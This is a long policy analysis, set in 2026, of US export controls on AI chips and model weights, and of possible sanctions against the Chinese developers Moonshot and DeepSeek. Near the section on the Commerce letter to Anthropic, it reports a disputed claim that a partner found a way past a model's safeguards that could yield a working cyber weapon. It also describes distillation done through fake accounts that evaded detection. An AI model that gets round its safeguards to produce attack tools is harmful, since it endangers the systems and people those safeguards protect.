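Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the control still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a data centre in Indonesia starts with local customers and later switches to Chinese ones, the change of use can itself require a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original export. A reseller also cannot avoid the control by building US chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

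Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which threatens their next order of chips. BIS does not call the continued service a violation, perhaps because a data centre that keeps serving the same customer on the same machines has not transferred anything. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments as contestable, so this part may end up in court.

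BIS will review applications case by case, whereas Zhipu's suppliers face a presumption of denial under the Entity List. A US administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could therefore approve many rentals without changing the rule.

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Amazon can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor has to apply for. The rule also repealed an unenforced export classification for model weights.

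### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A "significant volume" of computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

A chip's TPP is its highest score at any precision, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' scores, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

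The H200 has the same processing speed, so it gives the same number. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the limit. A B300 performs about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second and scores around 60,000, so 200 of them reach the limit. That is fewer than three of Nvidia's large racks, which hold 72 chips each.

This is a small allowance for a leading developer. The 20,000 H200s that Moonshot reportedly used for K3 come to about 316 million TPP, some 26 times the threshold. The January 2025 rule that BIS has just repealed had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. Chinese companies could not use that exception, and it counted shipments instead of access, but it gives some idea of what BIS used to regard as minor.

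DeepSeek reported that training V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 760 H100s, just under the threshold, could do that much computing in about five months. The rule therefore leaves room to train a model of V3's size, but one on the scale of K3 would take far too long.

To stop developers from avoiding the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several sites, BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are facilities networked, even if only digitally, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer who spread one training run over five sites would probably link them in this way. Separate jobs, such as small experiments or producing training data, need no connection between sites, so a developer could probably still divide those up.

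### The first effects and the delays of late November

Suppliers reacted within days. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, and two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule. Data centres in Asia were trying to rent spare capacity to US buyers, and rental prices had dipped. GPU Mart earns money from such sales, so Duhamel has some reason to exaggerate the surge, but the fall in rental prices is consistent with his account.

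By late November Zhipu was behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot expected that the interval between its major releases could double. The remote access rule is very unlikely to have caused Zhipu's delay. Training and testing a flagship takes months, the rule was about a week old, and data centres with existing Chinese customers had until February to get a licence.

An earlier shortage of chips is a better explanation. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was holding its overseas cloud partners to a 51% non-Chinese quota, and that black market prices for B300 racks had risen to $2.8 million. Nvidia was therefore restricting the rental market before BIS acted, quite possibly because it expected the rule. The rule itself could matter a good deal in the future period that Moonshot's forecast covers.

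The other possible cause is US laboratories' effort to stop distillation, for instance by blocking accounts that query their models in bulk. A chip shortage should mostly slow the training of a new base model, the experiments that come before it, and the service to customers afterwards. Losing access to the answers of American models should mostly slow the later training that teaches a finished base model to write code or use tools.

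A late flagship fits either explanation, because a flagship needs both a new base model and a lot of later training. The causes also compound each other, since copying a stronger model's answers saves computing power that a developer would otherwise spend on trial and error. Evidence from after February should be more informative. If BIS refuses licences and Chinese developers keep issuing frequent updates to old base models while new base models arrive late, chips are probably the main constraint. If updates become rare too, the measures against distillation probably explain more of the delay. On the evidence available in late November, chip scarcity had probably contributed to the delays, the rule had barely begun to, and the share due to distillation was unknown.

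### Smuggling, efficiency, Chinese chips and enforcement

Smuggling continued after the rule took effect. Stan reports that B300 servers were still on sale in Shenzhen, where one vendor said that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. The chips that data centres are now reselling could add to this supply if some of the buyers are front companies. But smuggled servers tend to arrive in small lots, at high prices and without the manufacturer's support, and a large training run needs thousands of matching chips in one place. Developers had been able to rent chips legally at that scale, so closing off rentals probably matters more than further arrests in Shenzhen.

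Chinese developers have also become good at training with less computing power. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 without a new base model. Supporters of the controls reply that an American laboratory with ten times the chips can use the same techniques. This is a good answer if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, but a much weaker one if it is to keep a dangerous ability, such as building working cyberattacks, out of openly published models. Efficiency gains keep lowering the number of chips needed for any fixed level of ability, so the controls can only delay Chinese developers from reaching it.

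Chinese-made chips are the longer-term problem. Huawei's recovery shows that a blocked customer with enough money and state support will find substitutes, and Zhipu has already adapted a model to seven Chinese chip platforms. But supply remains limited, partly because Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Huawei also seems to have needed help from abroad. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside one of its Ascend AI chips, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to persuade a foreign factory that their order is not for a restricted AI chip. That should slow the substitutes, though it also gives Beijing more reason to fund them whatever the cost.

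Enforcement may be the weakest part of these controls. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

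The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did little to hide the disagreement over the rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. The agency that resisted the rule will now decide the licence applications. It must also rely on foreign data centre owners to identify their real customers, even though a Chinese developer can rent through a shell company.

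Two things partly make up for this. First, the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which gives Malaysia or Thailand a reason to help enforce it. Second, Nvidia supplies nearly all the chips in question, and it has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. That probably did more, and much faster, than BIS inspectors could. But Nvidia could reverse that decision just as quickly, and a later administration could repeal the rule. The House has passed a bill that would put remote access under export control by statute, but it is not yet law.

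The rule may even encourage some Chinese companies to publish their weights. It restricts chips for running models as well as for training them. Moonshot was already short of capacity when it launched K3, and the rule could make it harder for the company to serve customers from rented machines abroad. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve them instead. A US buyer can take over the B300s that data centres no longer want to rent to Chinese developers and lawfully use them to run K3.

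## The January 2025 rule on model weights and its repeal

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models abroad. It applied the same requirement to weights that foreign laboratories trained on controlled American chips. The rule exempted published weights. BIS never enforced the control on other weights and repealed it in November 2026. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to two models more tightly than the rule would have.

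### The classification and its threshold

BIS gives each kind of controlled item an export control classification number (ECCN). The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model whose developer had used 10^26 or more operations to train it. Parameters meant any values a model learns in training. The operation count included the arithmetic of the main training run and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting data.

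BIS also explained how to count. For a simple model with N parameters, each item of training data takes 2N operations on the forward pass, when the model produces its output, and 4N on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Training on D items therefore takes:

operations = 6 × N × D

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data comes to 3 × 10^26 training operations, three times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the best-known Chinese open model of the time, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. It comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered its weights even if DeepSeek had never published them.

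The counting rules also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a laboratory used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model mostly on the answers of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The new model's total would be at least 2.4 × 10^26, so it would be controlled.

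BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS focused on weights because a rival who copies a model's design still can't use the model without its weights, and can't train new weights without thousands of advanced chips.

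Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, or to transfer them between parties within a foreign country. BIS would presume denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters outside the United States and eighteen listed allies and partners, including France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from the listed countries could use a licence exception if they met security conditions and did not take the weights to China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS placed no new limits on using an API to send requests from a customer's software to a hosted model.

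### Weights produced abroad

A separate foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), covered weights that a laboratory produced outside the United States. BIS treated advanced chips and servers as "major components" of the plant that produces weights, so that a data centre would count as a plant.

Foreign weights came under US jurisdiction if they met the description in 4E091 and the laboratory had produced them with listed chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. This applied wherever the weights went next, and fine-tuning or compressing them on uncontrolled hardware did not end US jurisdiction. Since nearly every large training cluster outside China ran on Nvidia chips, the rule would have covered almost any foreign laboratory that reached the threshold and kept its weights private.

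BIS also warned cloud companies about training controlled models for customers from outside the favoured countries. For example, a US provider that trained one for the American subsidiary of an Indian company had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If the provider ignored the risk, it could be held partly responsible for an unlicensed export.

### Why BIS left out published weights

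A note to 4E091 excluded any model whose parameters were "published" as the EAR define the term. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also decided that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". Among those benefits, small research groups could study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, small companies could make specialised products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for themselves. BIS said the government would keep watching for new risks.

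The facts behind that decision have since changed. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has come within months of the best closed models on cyber tasks, and its safeguards are weak. It is harder to tell whether Moonshot's K3 passed 10^26 training operations. The 20,000 H200 chips it reportedly used would need nearly five months to reach that total at 40% of their peak sixteen-bit speed.

The exclusion also covered a model that a company fine-tuned from a published one and kept private, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The binding text set this limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher, although BIS's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.

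Open models also affected which closed models needed a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. A second note therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would require to match the most capable published model. Developers could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to classify them.

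The most capable published model could come from any country, so a release in Beijing could have lifted the licence requirement from a closed model in California. But the note compared models by the number of operations used to train them, which is an imperfect guide to capability. If a Chinese laboratory matched a leading model with only 5 × 10^25 operations and published its methods, the count would still be below 10^26 and no closed model would be exempted. A weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need a licence even though anyone could download a better one.

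### A French laboratory with 3 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a laboratory with its headquarters in Paris uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model on Nvidia chips in France. The model is three times over the threshold and comes from controlled chips, so the weights are subject to the EAR until the laboratory publishes them. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI policy documents, gives these results:

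| What the laboratory does | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Keeps the weights on its own servers in France | No licence needed |
| Sends them to a German insurer in Frankfurt | No licence if the storage meets the security conditions |
| Sends them to an Indian bank, in Mumbai or at its Paris branch | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Publishes them | No licence needed, whoever downloads them |

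If the laboratory keeps the weights private, it exports nothing. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export to the employee's country, but the rule exempted permanent staff of companies based in the listed countries. An Indian engineer on the laboratory's permanent staff could work with the weights. The laboratory could also sell API access to the Indian bank, because the bank would receive only the model's answers.

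Sending the weights to another company triggers the licence requirement, even if both companies are in Paris. The German insurer could use the exception for listed countries, but it would have to keep the weights on machines that hold no other organisation's data, in a facility that meets a strict US government security standard. The Indian bank's Paris branch could not use the exception, because its headquarters are in India.

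Publishing the weights removed the control completely. The laboratory could not send its weights to the Indian bank without a licence that BIS would probably refuse, but it could post them online, where both the bank and the Chinese army could download them. Even the security conditions for data centres ended with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication". The rule therefore gave developers a reason to publish. That reason probably mattered little to companies that make their money by selling access, since few would give away an expensive model to avoid paperwork. It could matter more to a company like Moonshot, which publishes its weights anyway.

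Another developer's release could also change the laboratory's position. If a Chinese developer published a model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the French model would fall below the new level, and the laboratory could send its weights to Mumbai without a US licence.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a 13 May press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The weights control therefore never stopped a transfer, and it would not have applied to an open release anyway.

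The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Pillsbury says companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. In guidance on chips dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) still described its non-enforcement policy as current.

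The White House seemed to rule out controls on open models. In August 2025 Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed them, and contrasted this with talk in Washington a year earlier of banning open weights, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported. His July 2026 accusations against Moonshot concerned its chips and distillation, not its decision to publish model weights.

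BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented chips. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the equivalent rule for chips. The public can comment on the changes until 19 January 2027.

### The letter to Anthropic

4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced when Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the is-informed letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Within hours, the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

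The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

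The Commerce Department had eased the restriction by 1 July. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

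### The arguments over its legal basis

The letter cites two provisions. One is in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the main statute behind the EAR, and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

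Rozenshtein, writing before the grounds were public, thought the legal framework at least plausible. He considers weights the best fit for export controls. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when customers use a model through an API, so a control on weights alone would have affected the company's foreign employees and hardly any users. Such a control might also have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

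The government could argue instead that the model's answers are controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a working attack might qualify. The control list's existing entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software" would give this argument some support. But that entry makes exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so it would not cover everything a security team asks a model to do. Blocking every foreign user from asking about anything would be even harder to justify. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which is the point the two sides dispute.

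Mayer Brown sets out several objections:

- The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter does not identify the controlled item for which the model is supposed to be necessary.
- The letter departs from BIS's long-standing view that remote use of software is not an export when the user receives no technology or source code.
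- The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet the letter applies to foreign persons from every country.

The objection about remote access is probably the strongest. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would create the power that the letter assumes BIS already has. The Diffusion Rule, BIS's most ambitious attempt to control AI, did not restrict API access. BIS again avoided declaring remote access an export in its November rule on rented chips, which suggests that its lawyers did not want to rely on the letter's theory.

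Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, has asked a court to cancel the letter, arguing that it exceeds the government's statutory authority. The company also invokes the informational materials exemption, but that clause limits IEEPA, and the letter relies on ECRA. The argument has some basis because BIS lists both statutes as authority for the part of the EAR that contains section 744.22. The government would probably answer that ECRA alone is enough.

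### If BIS narrowed the published exclusion

BIS could write a new version of 4E091 that covered published weights, and change the general exclusion for published material to match. It could do this quickly, because ECRA exempts export control rules from the usual requirement for advance notice and comment. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary holding category on the control list, for models with particular technical features, and has models like Anthropic's in mind. To use 0Y521 for K3, BIS would still have to deal with the exclusion for published material.

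Such a rule would bind US hosts most directly. Hugging Face would need a licence to send K3 from an American server to a user in Berlin, unless BIS created an exception for allies. The company would have to check its users' locations and perhaps their nationalities, because giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export. American developers of open models would face the same duties unless BIS limited the rule to foreign models.

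If BIS also revived the foreign direct product rule without the exemption for publication, it could claim jurisdiction over K3 wherever the file was, on the ground that Moonshot trained it on American chips. Moonshot's upload to ModelScope would then need a US licence. BIS could not make Moonshot apply for one. It could put the company on the Entity List or refuse chip licences to its suppliers, but it can do both already. The claim would matter more to a laboratory in an allied country that has American customers and staff. It would not cover a model trained entirely on chips outside the EAR.

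A narrower exclusion would do little about the usual worry in Washington, that Americans are using Chinese models. An American who downloads K3 from ModelScope exports nothing, and neither does a US company that runs its own copy for American customers. The rule would mostly keep American websites from giving the file to foreigners, who could still get it from ModelScope in China or from a mirror outside the United States.

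A licence requirement would have more effect on American open models than on foreign ones. If a US laboratory planned to publish a model with dangerous cyber abilities, the requirement could stop the release before any copy existed elsewhere. BIS would have a much better security argument for restricting that model than for restricting a foreign model already on a Chinese site.

The main legal objection would rest on the First Amendment. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a prior restraint, which courts seldom allow, and opponents would argue that weights and code are protected speech. The government would reply that it is regulating what the file does, not any idea it expresses. A court that accepted this would still probably ask what the restriction achieves when the same file is available abroad. ECRA similarly requires officials who identify emerging technologies for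 control to consider their development in foreign countries and whether controls would limit their spread. In 2025, BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because it judged that controlling models foreign developers already supplied would be ineffective.

### If BIS sent a letter to a US host

BIS could act faster by sending an is-informed letter than by issuing a new rule. The letter could require Hugging Face to get a licence before letting any foreign person download K3, and the requirement would apply at once.

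An export letter would probably lead Hugging Face to take K3 down for everyone. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, even though it knew far more about its paying customers than Hugging Face knows about people who download public files. Americans could therefore lose the most convenient source for K3, although BIS has no power over a purely domestic download. Large cloud companies might then drop the model as a precaution, without receiving letters of their own.

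The letter would bind only the company that received it. Several other providers offer K3, and BIS would need to write to each one it could reach. ModelScope would keep the file online, and anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them. The letter to Anthropic worked within hours because Anthropic had never released the two models' weights and controlled the only authorised service for them.

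A host would also have a better legal defence than Anthropic. Section 744.22(b) applies to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. BIS might rely on ECRA directly, since the exclusion for published material is in its own regulations, not in the statute. But a court would probably ask why a letter to one company should override a regulation that BIS had left in force for everyone else. BIS would very likely have to narrow the exclusion first for such a letter to hold up in court.

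If the exclusion were gone, BIS would have a stronger case against Hugging Face's download page than against a cloud company that runs K3 for foreign customers. Sending the weights file abroad would be an ordinary export of software or technology. The cloud company sends only answers, so it could still use the objection about remote access that Mayer Brown raises for Anthropic.

A letter would be easier to defend if it concerned weights that a Chinese developer had uploaded privately to a US server before release, because the exclusion for published material would not yet apply. The developer could respond by uploading its own copy to a server outside the United States. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

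## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek: the sanctions debate of 2026

US officials threatened Chinese publishers of open weights for much of 2026, but by early December they do not appear to have listed or sanctioned any of them. They had agreed on a penalty for DeepSeek but then held it back. They made their accusations against Moonshot when only the company had the weights of Kimi K3, and Moonshot published the weights five days later.

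### DeepSeek's unpublished listing

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The Commerce Department left the entries unpublished, as Stan (2026) explains in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A senior State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. But since late 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has avoided listing Chinese companies because he fears raising tensions with Beijing, according to people quoted in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

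Any department on the committee can block a company's removal from the list. Commerce can in effect block an addition too, by not publishing it, as happened with DeepSeek. The case against DeepSeek, as officials described it, was more specific than the one sentence BIS published about Zhipu. But BIS listed Zhipu four days before the Biden administration left office, so the officials responsible did not have to deal with China's response, while the Trump administration had a trade truce to protect.

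S&P Global (2026) reported that by July 2026 BIS had gone longer without adding anyone to the list than at any time since 2008. BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was overshadowing an essential security tool. Kessler told a House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

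The delay probably mattered little for DeepSeek's models. As with Zhipu, a listing would have added little to the countrywide chip controls and would not have stopped Americans from downloading the weights. The delay probably did more harm in the case of obscure companies. One of the sources in Malay Mail said it matters more to list those companies because a US supplier may not know what they do. Several of them had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland.

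BIS added seven companies to the Entity List in late November 2026, including Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) places them in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS acted because they might divert chips, and the listings are unrelated to publishing models. The listings also suggest that BIS finds it easier to list a Chinese laboratory's suppliers outside China than the laboratory itself.

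### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models. By 20 July officials were again discussing how to limit the use of Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distillation and switched access methods to avoid detection. He also repeated the administration's complaints about Moonshot's chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on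 American IP" and warned that the government could sanction Chinese companies over distillation.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway. Before that, a threat could in principle have persuaded the company to keep them private, since nobody else was known to have a copy. After that, sanctions could affect Moonshot's business and its next model, but they could not take K3 back from anyone who had it.

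### Whether distillation explains K3

Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who thinks Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" because of the timing.

The dates support Lambert. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, shortly after its release, because of the Commerce Department's letter, and stayed offline for about two and a half weeks. Moonshot could therefore have queried the model for a few days in early June and for perhaps two weeks in July before announcing K3. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train, so most of K3's training must have come before Fable 5's release.

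A few weeks could still be enough for a developer to use another model's answers in the last stage of training. The government may also have evidence it has not published. Kratsios could be right that Moonshot queried Fable on a large scale even if he is wrong about how much K3 gained from it.

Earlier Claude models are more plausible sources for distillation. Before Fable came out, American laboratories had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large distillation campaigns. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation. Most of the public evidence comes from the American companies that say their models were targeted.

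The government can justify punishing Moonshot just by showing that the company broke the rules, but to argue that stopping distillation would delay K4, it has to show that Moonshot needs answers from American models, which nobody has publicly shown.

### What each proposal would forbid

*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the measures officials floated after K3. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives more detail on one of them.

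| Proposal | What it would forbid | Effect on the published K3 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplying Moonshot with items subject to the EAR without a licence | None directly |
| Emergency order under IEEPA | Commercial dealings involving Chinese models | Would threaten paid hosting; free downloads may be exempt |
| Government ban | Using Chinese models in government systems | None in private business |
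| Official warnings | Nothing | Would put off cautious companies |
| Disclosure rule | Using a Chinese model without saying so | Would put off companies with a public brand |

An Entity List entry is better suited to the complaint about chips than to the one about American dependence on Chinese models. Some officials seemed to want an entry to address that dependence, an approach *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

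An IEEPA order would do more, because the president could restrict what Americans buy from Moonshot as well as what they sell to it. But it would conflict with the exemption for informational materials, most clearly when someone downloads a finished model file for free.

A ban on government use is legally the safest of these options, since the government can choose its own software. Its effect would depend on how far it extended to contractors. If contractors only had to keep Chinese models out of their government work, they could still use K3 elsewhere. If they had to certify that they used no Chinese models at all, many large companies would probably drop them to protect their federal business.

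Warnings from intelligence agencies or financial regulators could change a company's liability even though they would not ban anything. A bank that ignored a written warning from its regulator would struggle to argue after a breach that it had taken reasonable care. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory, which the House committees used in their investigation of Chinese models.

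In November, the Treasury and OSTP discussed a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters' sources described the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether it had much support. The plan would affect a well-known brand far more than an unknown software supplier, and a company that buys a product containing a renamed Chinese model may not know it has anything to disclose.

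*Regulate, Don't Ban* recommends a different route for complaints about stolen intellectual property. Anthropic could take its case to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. Anthropic would have to present evidence, and Moonshot could respond to it. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet, so an exclusion order would probably not stop anyone from downloading K3.

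### If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN List

An SDN listing is the harshest sanction available. US persons would have to end almost all dealings with Moonshot, freeze any of its property they held, and report that property to OFAC. Property includes contracts and debts as well as money. No model publisher of Moonshot's size has been listed before, so parts of what follows are uncertain.

If Moonshot were blocked, Hugging Face would first have to close its account or ask OFAC for a licence, and freeze any money it owed the company. Storing a blocked company's files and running its download page is a service to it, even if the company pays nothing. Hugging Face could argue that finished weights are informational materials, which it may go on distributing, but few hosts would want to test that argument when wilful violations can lead to prison.

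Hugging Face could more easily defend hosting a copy of K3 that an unrelated user had uploaded, because storing it is a service to that user, not to Moonshot. The model could stay on the site under that user's name unless Hugging Face removed every copy as a precaution. Alibaba's ModelScope, in China, would have no duty to remove any copies.

A large US cloud company that sells hosted inference would have a harder problem, because Moonshot's licence requires hosts with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. After the listing, the company would need OFAC's permission to sign one. If it had already signed, it could not carry out the agreement, and any payment it owed would go into a frozen account. If it kept selling K3 without an agreement, it would infringe Moonshot's copyright. Moonshot might be able to sue in a US court, but it could not collect damages without OFAC's permission.

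A start-up with revenue of $5 million does not need the agreement. It doesn't pay Moonshot or send it anything, so it could probably keep selling access to its own copy of K3. OFAC might object that the start-up still relies on a licence from a blocked company, and lawyers would want that question answered before the business grew. A company that routes requests to several providers would have to drop Moonshot's own service but could keep independent hosts that complied with the law.

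Very little would change at first for an American who had already downloaded K3. Running the model requires no contact with Moonshot, and its licence requires no payment from ordinary users. The user would have to stop buying access to Moonshot's service, and should not send the company bug fixes or test results, which OFAC could treat as services. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* predicts "hard questions" for firms that have built products on Chinese open weights. OFAC could answer most of them with a general licence, a public permission that covers everyone who meets its terms.

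A bank in Frankfurt is not a US person, so it could keep a euro account for Moonshot. But a dollar payment normally passes through a bank in New York, which would have to block it. The Frankfurt bank could be liable for causing the New York bank to break the rules. OFAC can also sanction foreigners who give a blocked company material support, so many banks would close the account even if they never handled dollars for Moonshot. A Chinese bank would face pressure to keep the account, since Chinese law lets a company sue those who help carry out foreign sanctions against it.

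The listing would therefore hurt Moonshot most by reducing its income. The company would lose American customers, dollar payments, and the licence fees it means to collect from large hosts. That could slow work on K4 if Moonshot couldn't replace the money in China. Americans could still get K3 for free, but fewer large companies would run it for them.

### The arguments over restrictions

Treasury and White House officials have a reasonable case for sanctioning large-scale deception. If a company uses fake accounts to copy a competitor's product, publishing the result for free does not excuse the copying and may increase the damage, since every other developer can then learn from the copy. Private defences have not stopped the practice. American laboratories have also been slow to tell each other what they know about attackers, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law allows them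 to share.

Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants to stop companies based in "an authoritarian state" from distilling American models. It also wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *Regulate, Don't Ban* objects that the restriction on distillation would remove Anthropic's main open competitors on the strength of unproven allegations. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but it is also one of the few companies able to see the queries allegedly used for distillation, so its evidence deserves examination.

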